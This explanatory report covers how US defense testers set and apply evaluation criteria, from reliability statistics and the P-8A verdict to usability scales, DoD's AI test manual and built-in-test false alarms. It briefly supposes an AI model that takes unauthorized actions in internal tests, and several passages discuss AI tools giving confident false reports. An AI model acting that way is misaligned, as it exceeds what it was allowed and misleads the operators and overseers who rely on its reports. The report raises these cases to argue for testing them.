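A button that fails half as often as the criterion allows would still fail the shorter test nearly four times in five. Testers can reduce the amount of testing with a sequential test, in which they decide whether to accept, reject or continue as results come in. According to the British manual, such a test may run longer than a fixed one in the worst case, but it finishes sooner on average when the equipment is as good as its designers intended.

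The formula also assumes that the presses are independent and represent real use. If one soldier presses one button 299 times in a dry office, the results are little evidence of how the buttons would work for a company in the rain. The same arithmetic would apply to rare misconduct by a software tool, such as a confident false report, and the trials would have to cover the situations in which the tool might misreport.

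### Estimating the time between failures

Reliability criteria often concern hours of use. Suppose several radios run for a total of 1,000 hours and fail four times. The estimated mean time between failures is 1,000 / 4 = 250 hours, but four failures are too few to pin down the true mean. If failures come at a constant rate and the testers fixed the length of the test in advance, they can calculate a lower confidence bound:

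lower bound = 2T / χ²(C; 2r + 2)

Here T is the total time, r is the number of failures and C is the confidence. The denominator is the value that a chi-square variable with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability C. For 80 percent confidence and four failures, that value is 13.44, and the bound is 2,000 / 13.44, or about 149 hours. Radios with a true mean of 149 hours would have a 20 percent chance of failing four times or fewer in the test.

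The plan should state whether the estimate or its lower bound must meet the threshold. If the threshold is 200 hours, the radio's estimate of 250 hours meets it but the lower bound does not. Both are below the 300 hours required in the example plan, but the test doesn't prove that the radio is worse than required, because a radio with a true mean of exactly 300 hours would fail four or more times in 1,000 hours about 43 percent of the time.

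Just before the initial operational test of the P-8A Poseidon, a Navy patrol aircraft, testers estimated that its reliability was close to the required 11.7 flight hours between mission failures. DOT&E's late 2012 article *P-8A Poseidon* reports that they considered the result inconclusive because the aircraft had flown so few hours with the latest software.

A higher reliability threshold requires a longer test. Even with no failures, a test must run for 1.61 times the threshold to demonstrate it at 80 percent confidence. The first reliability requirement for the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a successor to the Humvee, was 4,500 miles between mission failures, which would require more than 7,200 failure-free miles. After DOT&E and others questioned whether the figure was achievable or necessary, the users' representatives lowered it to 2,400 miles, which reduced the minimum test length to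 about 3,900 miles.

Evaluators also need to convert the mean time between failures, M, into the chance of completing a mission of length t without a failure. If the failure rate is constant, that chance is e^(−t/M). A radio with a mean of 250 hours has a 75 percent chance of lasting 72 hours, and one with a mean of 149 hours has a 62 percent chance. DOT&E estimated that the new catapults on the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* had a 67 percent chance of getting through one day of sustained flying without a critical failure, but less than a 7 percent chance of getting through a four-day surge.

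### From several measures to one rating

Someone first has to decide which data count, and in the Navy a scoring board does this. Under OPTEVFOR's handbook, the board determines whether the data are valid for an operational test, whether each run met the planned conditions within tolerance, and how to score each event, for example as a hit or a miss. These decisions can change the answer to an issue. If the plan for a radar test called for heavy rain but only light drizzle fell, throwing out that run might raise or lower the radar's score.

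The evaluator resolves an issue using the method set in the test plan. The Army compares the results with the criteria attached to each issue. The Navy uses satisfactory and unsatisfactory ratings, as well as color codes for its assessments in technology demonstrations.

A strict rule would require every measure to meet its threshold. This is simple, but it makes a good system more likely to fail an issue that has many measures. If the system has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent measures, it has only a 59 percent chance of passing all five. Averaging the scores avoids this problem but creates a worse one, because an excellent detection range could offset a fault that stops the convoy.

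Evaluators therefore consider the results together. Suppose the convoy stops 84 percent of drones against a threshold of 80 percent, but the crew gets 1.4 false alarms an hour against a limit of one. If the crew kept responding to warnings throughout the test, the evaluator could reasonably rate the issue satisfactory and report the false alarms as a fault. If the crew had begun to ignore warnings by the third day, the convoy would probably not keep stopping 84 percent of drones, and the same results would support an unsatisfactory rating.

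For programs on the oversight list, the test director also forms an opinion on the whole system. According to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a Defense Acquisition University page based on the 2020 test instruction, the director's report must address whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. Adequacy comes first because good scores don't show how a system performs in conditions that the test left out.

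### The P-8A and the Virginia class

The P-8A's main job is to find and sink submarines, but its key performance parameters covered reliability, self-protection, radios, and the ability to carry weapons and sonobuoys (floating sensors that listen for submarines) over a given distance. In DOT&E's fiscal 2013 report, Gilmore pointed out that an aircraft could meet all of these parameters and have "no mission capability whatsoever."

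*P-8A December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013), the program's official acquisition report, described the program as on track to meet all its key performance parameters. However, the testers had warned of a high risk to effectiveness because faults remained in the radar, other sensors and communications after months of software repairs. The Navy had also waived the requirement for wide-area acoustic search during the initial test and postponed installing the equipment for it.

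That test ran from September 2012 to March 2013 and took in 93 missions and 561 flight hours. DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon* article for fiscal 2013 gives separate findings for the main missions and qualities:

| Mission or quality | Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting submarines in a small area after a cue | Effective | Performance similar to that of the older P-3C |
| Full range of tasks in the concept of operations | Not effective | No equivalent of the P-3C's wide-area acoustic search; weak against evasive submarines |
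| Finding and tracking surface ships, unarmed | Effective | All-weather radar search; performance equal to the P-3C's |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | Not effective | Faults in radar imagery, sensor integration and data transfer |
| Suitability | Suitable | 93.6 percent of takeoffs on time; 1.6 percent of missions aborted in the air |
| Survivability | Survivable in permissive environments | No warning of radar-guided weapons |

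The aircraft flew well and rarely broke down, which is roughly what its key parameters required. But DOT&E described its submarine search capability as "only a small fraction" of what most Navy operational plans needed.

Supporters of the P-8A disputed the testers' emphasis more than their facts. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told a House committee that the testers' report was "factually correct" but did not tell the whole story, according to HRANA's *Kendall Pushes Back on Criticism of Navy’s P-8A Poseidon (UPDATED)*. Admiral Harry Harris, commander of the Pacific Fleet, flew on a P-8A mission and said the aircraft was exceeding its key performance parameters "by a wide margin", according to Military.com's *Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes* (2014). That remark did not address Gilmore's complaint that the parameters left out the mission.

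The Virginia-class attack submarine had the opposite result. It missed the thresholds for two key performance parameters in its initial operational test, but DOT&E still judged it effective and suitable because it did as well as or better than the older Los Angeles class in every mission area. In its short account, DOT&E doesn't name the two parameters or say how far the submarine fell short, so outsiders can't judge how generous the verdict was. The reasoning is at least consistent with the P-8A's, since in both cases the evaluators looked at what a crew could do with the system and compared it with the system already in service.

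### Fixed pass marks and judgment

In *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a National Research Council panel concluded that the Pentagon's use of operational testing in developing systems was "not coherent" and proposed a new approach. It also recommended modern statistical methods. In DOT&E's fiscal 2016 report, Gilmore wrote that operational testers did not fully embrace those methods until he gave them direction early in his tenure, more than a decade after the panel's report.

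The guidance that DOT&E's director summarized in the office's fiscal 2013 report reduced the importance of the pass mark. Under that guidance, the main goal of an operational test is to find out how performance changes across the conditions a unit will meet, and checking a threshold is a smaller part of that goal. The director considered a single hypothesis, such as "the detection distance is at least 2,300 meters", generally unsuitable as the basis for an operational test, because testing it doesn't show where the system works and where it doesn't. A commander can do more with the finding that a radar's detection distance drops by 600 meters in the rain than with a result that says only "pass".

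Thresholds can also be wrong. The program office for the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, built to shield troops from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, planned to test it only against the explosive charges specified in its key performance parameter, which were smaller than bombs already known in the theaters where it would serve. DOT&E insisted on larger charges, and the tests exposed serious weaknesses and large differences between models. The program office then developed design changes for vehicles in the field and on the production line.

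But there is a strong case for pass marks. An official who has seen the results and knows how much money has gone into a program can usually find a reason to excuse a shortfall, and a number agreed in advance makes that harder. *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* (Cherry, Easterling and colleagues, 2015) reported that half of the 52 major systems DOT&E covered between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, but all 52 went into full-rate production. Some of the misses may have been small or due to chance, but it is hard to believe they were all harmless.

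Pass marks work best for simple, repeatable properties. DOT&E used a statistical protocol to test the Enhanced Combat Helmet after a proposed change to increase manufacturing capacity. The helmets failed because too many small-arms rounds penetrated them. A tester can shoot at many nearly identical helmets, and everyone agrees on what a penetration means, but few Navy missions are as simple or repeatable.

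Judgment also depends on the standard the evaluator picks. The Lexington Institute's *Boeing Hitting its Stride with P-8 and KC-46A* criticized DOT&E for ignoring that most large programs add capabilities in phases. The Navy did plan to add wide-area search in the P-8A's second increment, as DOT&E noted in its article. "Not effective" was therefore a fair description of the aircraft as tested, but readers who take it as a forecast of the finished program will be misled and think the testers unfair.

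Most of the examples in favor of judgment come from DOT&E, whose influence depends on the use of judgment, so they probably include few cases of the office judging badly. The P-8A example is still hard to dismiss, because the acquisition chief accepted the facts. The sensible course is to keep the thresholds, write down before the test how the results will be combined, and require the evaluator to give reasons for any departure. Those reasons matter most for a criterion on an unfamiliar subject, because its first threshold is likely to be a guess.

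The statistical part of the reform continued after Gilmore left. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, who has performed the director's duties since 2025, still supported design of experiments but promised to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals. He also wants evaluations to use data from contractor tests, developmental tests and early use in the field. The added data would narrow the confidence bounds if the earlier tests resemble operations.

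### What an unfavorable verdict stops

An unfavorable report from the test director gives officials a reason not to begin full-rate production, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

Test results sometimes lead a service to cancel part of a program. The Army had planned to give its infantry brigades a set of sensors, some of which had key performance parameters that required only recognizable images of faces at a certain distance. In a realistic test, enemy soldiers easily spotted the large antennas that sent the images back, and many of the sensors were useless to the troops even though they met their parameters. DOT&E reports that the Army canceled the unnecessary parts of the program.

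More often, the program continues with a list of repairs and another test. The Army's integrated air and missile defense system went into a limited user test against DOT&E's advice. The system was so immature that the testers could evaluate less than a third of the effectiveness measures, and the results were poor for effectiveness, suitability and survivability. DOT&E recommended that the Army fix the critical faults and repeat the test.

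A program can also buy systems before testing has settled the issues. The DoD Inspector General's *Naval Air Systems Command Needs to Improve Management of Waiver Requests* (2015) reports that by the time of the P-8A's full-rate production decision, the program manager had accepted 13 aircraft, at a cost of $2.6 billion, that could not fully perform their primary missions. The report urges the Navy to make program managers request waivers for criteria they haven't met.

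The Navy kept working on the faults after production went ahead. In its fiscal 2015 report, DOT&E found that the new wide-area search system was effective in some conditions but fell short of the full capability that the Navy's concept of operations required. The Navy was still correcting more than 60 open deficiencies. It planned to retest the search system during operational testing that ended in 2018, but DOT&E reported that the Navy could not finish because no target submarine was available.

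## Criteria for usability, trust, safety and conduct

Most of the criteria discussed so far concern whether a system does its job, such as whether the convoy stops the drones or the radio's messages arrive in time. Pentagon evaluators can also mark a system down if its users get headaches, can't find the right menu or trust it when they shouldn't. The department's rules allow such criteria for any system, and a separate manual adds more for systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). Few of these criteria include numbers, which limits what evaluators can use them to decide.

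### What counts as a non-performance criterion

A non-performance criterion is a standard for how a system behaves or affects people, rather than how well it does its mission task. For example, if two radars each help their convoys stop 84 percent of drones, but the display of one gives the crew headaches, evaluators would prefer the other radar even though the mission results are the same. A limit on headaches is therefore a non-performance criterion.

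Reliability mostly falls outside the definition, although the Pentagon counts it under suitability. A radar that breaks down often will let more drones through over a month, so reliability is performance measured over time. How a radar fails, however, does fall within the definition. One radar might sound an alarm when it stops working, while another keeps showing an empty screen that the crew takes for a clear sky. Both could average 300 hours between failures, and only a criterion on the system's behavior would distinguish them.

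Safety usually falls inside the definition, because an injured operator matters even if the mission succeeds. The exception is equipment designed to protect people. A helmet's mission task is to stop bullets, so the share of rounds that penetrate it is a measure of performance, but neck strain from its weight is not.

A usability criterion can catch a problem that the mission results don't yet show. A confusing menu slows the operator down, so some of its effect should already appear in those results. But a good crew can often make up for a bad design by working harder, and a three-day test may end before the extra effort wears them out.

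The same reasoning applies to a tool that reports its own uncertainty. If its task is to forecast the chance of fog, the accuracy of its probabilities is part of its performance. If its task is to identify vehicles and it attaches a confidence level to each answer, a criterion on overstated confidence would concern conduct, because two tools could identify equally many vehicles while one habitually overstates its confidence.

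### What the general rules already admit

Department of Defense Manual 5000.100 requires the master plan to include measures of suitability. Its list covers the system's usability and operators' workload, situational awareness, trust in the system, and "capacity for responsible use," with separate entries for safety hazards and training. Planners could write an issue about whether operators can rely on what a tool reports about itself without amending the manual.

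"Capacity for responsible use" comes closest to conduct. It is best read as a property of the person and the system together, namely whether the design lets an operator use the system with judgment. A targeting aid that gives the operator two seconds to approve a strike would reduce that capacity. So would a tool that doesn't show how uncertain its answers are, because the operator couldn't tell which ones to check.

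### Measuring workload and usability

Testers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number is worse on all six scales.

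The operator then looks at every possible pair of the six and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times the operator picks an item becomes its weight. Suppose a radar operator in the convoy gives these answers:

| Item | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
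| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |

workload = (4 × 70 + 0 × 20 + 5 × 80 + 2 × 40 + 3 × 60 + 1 × 50) / 15 = 66

Many testers skip the pairwise comparisons and take a plain average, which here would be about 53. Whether this operator's score meets a workload limit of 60 therefore depends on the version used, so the plan needs to specify the version in advance.

The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke developed in the 1980s, is shorter. Users mark their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements are favorable, such as that the system is easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavorable, such as that it is needlessly complex. Testers subtract 1 from each odd answer, subtract each even answer from 5, add the results and multiply by 2.5:

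score = 2.5 × [(sum of odd answers − 5) + (25 − sum of even answers)]

If an operator's answers add up to 20 on the odd-numbered items and 10 on the even-numbered items, the score is 2.5 × (15 + 15) = 75. Scores range from 0 to 100 but aren't percentages. The average across several hundred published studies is about 68, so a score of 50 is well below average.

Such a score is less precise when the test is small. If 20 operators give an average of 75 with a standard deviation of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 66 to 84. The average meets a threshold of 70, but the interval extends below it, so the test hasn't demonstrated that typical users would rate the system that highly.

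### Measuring awareness, trust and responsible use

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Mica Endsley developed a common method for measuring it, in which testers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions with known answers, such as how many drones are approaching and from which direction. The score is the share of correct answers. The method works well in a simulator, but testers can't freeze a real convoy, so in the field they have to ask questions over the radio or collect ratings afterward.

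Heather Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that supports the test director's office, validated a trust questionnaire in *Initial validation of the trust of automated systems test (TOAST)* (2020). Users rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Some concern their understanding of the system, including its limitations, and the others concern its performance, including whether it behaves consistently. Testers average the ratings for each group of statements separately.

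The two averages are more useful than a single one. An operator who scores 6 on understanding and 3 on performance knows the radar well and may be right to think poorly of it. An operator with the opposite scores is relying on a radar he or she doesn't understand.

A trust criterion should require more than a high questionnaire score, because trust is only good when the system deserves it. Suppose a radar issues 100 warnings, 80 real and 20 false. A crew that acts on 76 of the real warnings and 15 of the false ones trusts the radar a great deal, but it follows three out of four false warnings. Plans can avoid this problem by pairing the questionnaire with a record of what operators did when the system was right and when it was wrong.

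No widely used scale measures responsible use. Testers could stage situations in which a careful operator should hold fire, ask for a second source or switch the system off, and count how often operators do so. The count would depend on the operators' training as well as the system's design, as most operational results do.

### The test director's rules for surveys

J. Michael Gilmore set out rules for questionnaires in a June 2014 memorandum, *Guidance on the Use and Design of Surveys in Operational Test and Evaluation*. He wanted surveys to capture what operators think and experience, not to replace measurements that instruments can make. Asking a gunner whether the radar showed drones beyond 2,300 meters would break that rule, because the radar's log records this.

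Gilmore favored established questionnaires, such as the two above, where they fit the purpose. Testers who write their own questions should keep them short and neutral, with one idea in each. "How much did the radar improve your awareness and reduce your workload?" implies that it did both, and an operator who noticed more drones but had to work harder can't answer it. In January 2017, the office issued a second memorandum on trying out surveys before a test and administering them.

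### Two tests in which users' experience counted

MHS GENESIS is the military's electronic health record. In an April 2018 report on the first hospitals and clinics to use it, the test director's office judged it neither effective nor suitable. Users could satisfactorily perform only 56 percent of the 197 tasks testers chose as measures, and they gave the system 37 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale. The office cited poor usability, weak training and weak help desk support among its reasons for finding the system unsuitable.

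The Integrated Visual Augmentation System is a set of Microsoft-built goggles that gives soldiers night vision and projects maps and other data in front of their eyes. In a 2022 operational test, most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain or nausea. More than 80 percent of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours, according to Bloomberg's account of the test director's report. The soldiers also hit fewer targets with the goggles than with their existing equipment, and took longer to hit them. Congress then refused most of the $400 million the Army had requested for more goggles, and the Army ordered a redesign.

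Both systems also had poor mission results, so neither failed on users' experience alone. The software's usability score of 37 suggested that its design contributed to the low task score, which a hospital might otherwise have blamed on staff who were new to the software. For the goggles, three hours of use is short compared with most infantry missions, so the symptoms suggested that performance would get worse in longer operations.

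Both programs also learned of the problems late. In December 2025 GAO recommended that test policy require ongoing input from end users, which would let developers hear such complaints while they can still change the design. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### A limit on harm

Non-lethal weapons provide a clearer example of a numerical criterion for something other than performance. These weapons include rubber projectiles and devices that drive people away with light, sound or heat. Under Department of Defense Instruction 3200.19, issued in 2012, developers must characterize a weapon's effects on people, including the risk of significant injury. The program's requirements should state both the acceptable level of risk and the effect the weapon must achieve.

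The pairing is important because either criterion alone would be easy to meet. A projectile could avoid hurting anyone by being too soft to stop a rioter, or stop everyone by being hard enough to break bones. A criterion on honest reporting must also be paired with another, because a tool could avoid all overconfidence by attaching a warning to every answer.

An injury limit is hard to verify directly. If the limit were 1 percent, testers would need 299 exposures without a significant injury to demonstrate it at 95 percent confidence, by the same arithmetic as for the radio's emergency button. No one could justify firing at 299 volunteers, so evaluators have to combine instrumented dummies, models of injury and medical data, and their verdict is only as reliable as the models. Software is easier to test because testers can put thousands of questions to a tool without hurting anyone.

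### The manual on AI-enabled systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Test agencies must collect data on several qualities that, in the manual's wording, will "inform" the judgment of effectiveness and suitability. They start with the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the glossary defines in a sentence or two each:

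- Responsible AI involves "appropriate levels of judgment and care" by the personnel and, in the manual's odd phrasing, by the AI capabilities themselves.
- Equitable AI is fair and operates without bias.
- Traceable AI comes with methods, data sources and documentation that the relevant personnel can understand and audit.
- Reliable AI has well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
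- Governable AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Test agencies must also evaluate safety, security and interpretability, which the manual defines as the degree to which humans can interpret a model's decisions. A longer list of criteria covers the human and the machine together, including how often the system performs unintended tasks, how well users recognize and react to unexpected behavior, and how well users can "predict and interpret" the system's actions, even outside the conditions it was designed for.

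The last item shows how testers could turn a general quality into a measure. Before each of 50 trials, they could ask the operator what the system will do next. Suppose the operator is right in 34 of 40 trials under normal conditions and in 4 of 10 under abnormal ones. The overall figure of 76 percent would look acceptable, but operators need to predict the system most when conditions are abnormal, and there the figure is 40 percent. Other items on the list can be treated in a similar way. The measures and thresholds below are invented:

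| Quality | Possible measure | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governable | Time the operator takes to shut the system down after it first does something unintended | Within 10 seconds in at least 95 percent of trials |
| Traceable | Share of past decisions that a trained reviewer can reconstruct from the records | At least 90 percent |
| Interpretability | Share of warnings for which the operator can correctly name the cause | At least 80 percent |
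| Reaction to unexpected behavior | Share of planted faults that the operator notices before they affect the mission | At least 90 percent |

The manual contains no such numbers. "Responsible" and "equitable" would be harder to convert than the qualities in the table, because people disagree about what counts as appropriate care or fair treatment. The drafters would first have to decide what each word means for the particular system. For a tool that ranks soldiers for promotion, for example, they might compare error rates across groups.

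The verb "inform" gives evaluators a lot of discretion. They must gather evidence on whether users can predict the system's behavior, but no rule requires them to find the system unsuitable if users can't. The requirements for the test and evaluation master plan are somewhat firmer. The plan must "document and demonstrate alignment" with the five principles in the context of the mission, and it must include a strategy for evaluating how the human and machine work as a team.

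The manual's metrics for models are accuracy, precision and recall, none of which measures whether a model's stated confidence is realistic. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, precision is the share of the model's alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that it catches. Two models that are each right 80 percent of the time could have the same values on all three, even if one reports 99 percent confidence in every answer and the other reports a realistic 80 percent. The plan must explain how the team will derive additional metrics for its system, so a program could add one for stated confidence, but nothing prompts it to.

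### The exclusion of generative AI

Manual 5000.101 mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, such as labeled pictures of tanks. It "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI." Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, and generative AI produces new text or images, as chatbots do. According to the manual, it will be updated when test procedures for these types mature.

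Even so, test plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, and the manual gives "hallucinations" as one of two examples. The glossary defines a hallucination as "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content." A model that sorts pictures into tanks and trucks doesn't generate content, so the example mainly fits the kind of system the manual excludes. The drafters may have expected generative parts inside larger systems, or the word may be left over from a draft with a wider scope. If a program office cited the exclusion to avoid testing for hallucinations, a tester could cite the example to insist on it.

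The exclusion removes only the AI-specific procedures. A chatbot that the Pentagon buys through its acquisition system still falls under the general procedures in Manual 5000.100, which include entries on trust and responsible use. But its testers would lack the more detailed list, which includes an item on predicting the system's behavior. That item may matter more for a chatbot than for a picture classifier.

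No newer edition of either test manual had appeared by the summer of 2026. A July 2026 copy of the official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications* from the Department of War, as the department is now called, dates both manuals December 9, 2024 and records no changes to either. The list is better evidence that the rules remain in force than GAO's findings are. The department issued a new test manual in February 2026, but it covers developmental testing of cybersecurity.

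### Guidance on generative AI since 2024

Generative AI spread quickly through the department in the meantime. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for such tools, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work at the end of August, after months of security testing. Security testing deals with risks such as leaks and intrusions, so a tool could pass it and still mislead an officer about how certain its answers are.

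Most of the guidance for these tools comes from outside the operational test community. In *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's AI policy, announced a set of assessments for generative AI projects. The toolkit is for project leaders, who would use it to assess their own work. It was still the newest item on generative AI in CDAO's public list, *Resources*, in June 2026, though the office may have issued newer guidance internally. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for developmental testers, who work at an earlier stage than operational testers.

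Two later documents cover government purchasing. The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), issued on January 9, reportedly makes benchmarks of a model's "objectivity" a criterion for procurement. The White House memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is more relevant to honest uncertainty. Under it, language models that federal agencies buy "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory." It is unclear how far this rule applies to military systems, but it is a requirement on conduct and would become a criterion if it had a measure and a threshold.

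In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the US Congress told the Pentagon to set up a team under the CDAO's chief to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework is due by June 1, 2027, and must include performance standards, test procedures and "compliance with ethical principles". The team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use.

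The department then has until January 1, 2028 to assess all its major AI systems. One condition for counting as major is having at least 500 users a year, and GenAI.mil has more than 1.5 million. The law doesn't exclude generative AI, so the framework could fill the gap that Manual 5000.101 left. The framework might also reduce the ethical principles to a checklist, since the law doesn't define compliance. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models in the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which could leave testers less time for these assessments.

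### How much criteria without thresholds can decide

A skeptic could accept all of this and still argue that these criteria have little effect on decisions because they seldom have a threshold for passing. If a radio delivers 70 percent of its messages against a threshold of 90 percent, a program manager can't easily explain away the shortfall. But the manager can report that testers "considered" trust and interpretability, and without a threshold nobody can show that the system fell short.

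The Army's goggles program supports this argument. In an April 2022 audit, the DoD Inspector General found that the program had not defined a minimum level of user acceptance, and warned that the Army could spend up to $21.88 billion on goggles that soldiers might not want to use. The Army had surveyed soldiers repeatedly but had not agreed how poor their answers had to be to stop the purchase. MHS GENESIS did have a usability score, which was very low. The Pentagon made changes, but later tests still found usability problems, and it finished installing the system in 2024.

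The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to standardize AI safety thresholds for procurement and to develop metrics for teams of humans and AI. Standard thresholds would make it harder for each program to choose a convenient one. However, they would have to vary with the use, because a single limit would be either too strict for a tool that drafts routine emails or too loose for one that identifies targets.

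Thresholds also constrain officials less than the skeptic assumes. The reliability record of 2006 to 2011 showed that major systems can miss a threshold and still go into full-rate production. Officials who want a system can overrule a numerical result just as they can overrule a written judgment. A numerical threshold does make the decision to overrule visible, but this is a smaller advantage than the skeptic claims.

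A harm criterion with a numerical limit can have immediate effects. In 2015, ejection tests of the F-35 fighter with lightweight dummies produced dangerous loads on the neck. The services barred pilots who weighed less than 136 pounds from flying the aircraft until 2017, when engineers had finished modifying the seat and the helmet. Engineers had accepted limits on neck loads long before the tests, so no one had to argue about what the results meant.

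A company could also stop a civilian release because of a system's conduct, even without an agreed numerical threshold. Suppose internal tests show that a new AI model does its tasks well but sometimes takes unauthorized actions, so the company postpones the release. The company would have both run the tests and made the decision. The Pentagon separates those roles because a developer under more commercial pressure, or with less cautious management, might interpret the same results differently.

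The lack of thresholds is therefore a serious weakness, but drafters can fix much of it. Usability and workload have established scales, and a plan can require a new system to score at least as well as the one it replaces. For example, soldiers already had night vision goggles, so the Army could have set its minimum by asking them to rate the old equipment first. The Pentagon's manuals have no such scale for how accurately a tool reports its own uncertainty, and there is often no predecessor to compare it with. Drafters would have to base that threshold on the consequences of wrong answers the tool gives with high confidence, and agree on it before anyone sees the results.

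## Systems tested on whether they report their own state correctly

For decades, testers have judged equipment much simpler than AI tools on how accurately it reports its own state. An aircraft's built-in test reports failed parts to the crew, and testers count how often those reports are correct. A satellite navigation receiver calculates a limit on its own error, and aviation authorities restrict how often the true error may exceed that limit. Both kinds of equipment must meet numerical thresholds. Much of the wording of these criteria would suit a language model, but the method for proving that a navigation system meets them mostly would not.

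### Scoring a built-in test

Built-in test is the circuitry and software with which an aircraft or radar checks itself for faults. It raises an alarm when some value, such as a voltage or a temperature, crosses a preset limit. Testers usually score it on three measures:

correct detection = faults that the test reported / all confirmed faults

correct isolation = faults that it traced to the right unit / faults that it reported

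false alarm rate = false alarms / all alarms

Suppose testers run the hypothetical convoy radar for 600 hours and it develops 20 faults. The built-in test reports 18 of them and identifies the right unit to replace in 15 cases. It also raises six false alarms.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 18 / 20 | 90 percent |
| Correct isolation | 15 / 18 | 83 percent |
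| False alarm rate | 6 / (18 + 6) | 25 percent |

The isolation score depends on how precisely the test must locate a fault. DSI's *Glossary* (2017), from a vendor of diagnostic tools, uses the term "ambiguity group" for a set of parts that the diagnostics can't narrow down any further. If the radar's test traces a fault to a group of three circuit cards, the result counts as a failure if the program requires the exact card, but as a success if it accepts groups of three. The criterion therefore needs to state the largest acceptable group.

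The false alarm rate can also get worse when the radar gets better. If engineers make the radar more reliable and halve the number of faults, the true alarms fall from 18 to 9. The six false alarms remain, so the rate rises from 25 to 40 percent even though the built-in test hasn't changed. Some programs instead count false alarms per hour, which here gives one every 100 hours both before and after the improvement. A plan could usefully include both measures, because the percentage shows how much a crew should trust an alarm and the hourly figure how often false alarms will interrupt them.

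All of these formulas assume that testers know which faults were real. A technician who investigates an alarm after landing may find nothing wrong, either because the alarm was false or because the fault, such as a loose connector, appears only when the aircraft vibrates. Missed faults are harder to count because testers learn of them only if the crew or an inspector notices them. Testers can avoid these problems by planting faults, such as a dead card, but they tend to plant the kinds of fault they have already thought of.

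### False alarms on the V-22

Westervelt, in *Fixing BIT on the V-22 Osprey*, reports that the tiltrotor aircraft's built-in test (BIT) had a false alarm rate of 92 percent in the operational evaluation of 2000, against a threshold of less than 25 percent. The same test exceeded its objectives for detecting and isolating faults, so a criterion on detection alone would not have revealed the false alarms.

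A crew that ignored every alarm would have been right 23 times out of 25 and missed a real fault the other two times. At that false alarm rate of 92 percent, the 18 true alarms in the radar example would come with 207 false ones. If technicians spent two hours on each false alarm, they would lose 414 hours instead of 12.

An early Air Force evaluation of the CV-22, the special operations version of the V-22, found that high false alarm rates, frequent part failures and limited supply support delayed flights and created an excessive maintenance workload. But frequent alarms aren't necessarily false. According to DOT&E (2013), the ice protection system often failed its built-in checks on the ground during the CV-22's initial operational test in 2008, and two of its failure modes damaged the aircraft. A crew that had learned to dismiss alarms might have dismissed those failed checks too.

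Navy testers declared the V-22 effective and suitable in November 2000 despite the missed threshold, while the test director found it "not operationally suitable." Inside Defense (2005) attributes the director's finding mainly to reliability, maintainability, availability and interoperability. False alarms would have worsened some of these, but they were not the stated reason.

The program also obtained waivers for 22 of 23 deficiencies before the full-rate production decision, according to FlightGlobal. FlightGlobal listed the false alarm rate among the problems, so a waiver probably covered it. The Marine Corps maintained that none of its unmet thresholds was a major operational requirement. However, the Department of Defense inspector general noted in an August 2000 audit that the Navy's own test team considered the waived items major.

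After a second fatal crash that year, a review panel urged the program to reduce false alarms quickly, starting with the aircraft's software. DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft* (2005) judged the V-22 effective and suitable, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production that September.

A briefing published by the PHM Society (2009), a group for specialists in equipment health monitoring, lists "Eliminate False Alarms" among the reasons for the F-35 fighter's diagnostic technology. Elsewhere it describes the aim as a "very low false alarm rate," which is the better basis for a criterion because no test can show that false alarms never happen. The diagnostics were also meant to support automated logistics, so a false alarm could trigger an unnecessary repair or parts order before anyone checked whether the fault was real.

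### Integrity in satellite navigation

Built-in test mostly reports whether there is a fault. A navigation receiver has to report how large its error might be, which is closer to what people want from an AI tool.

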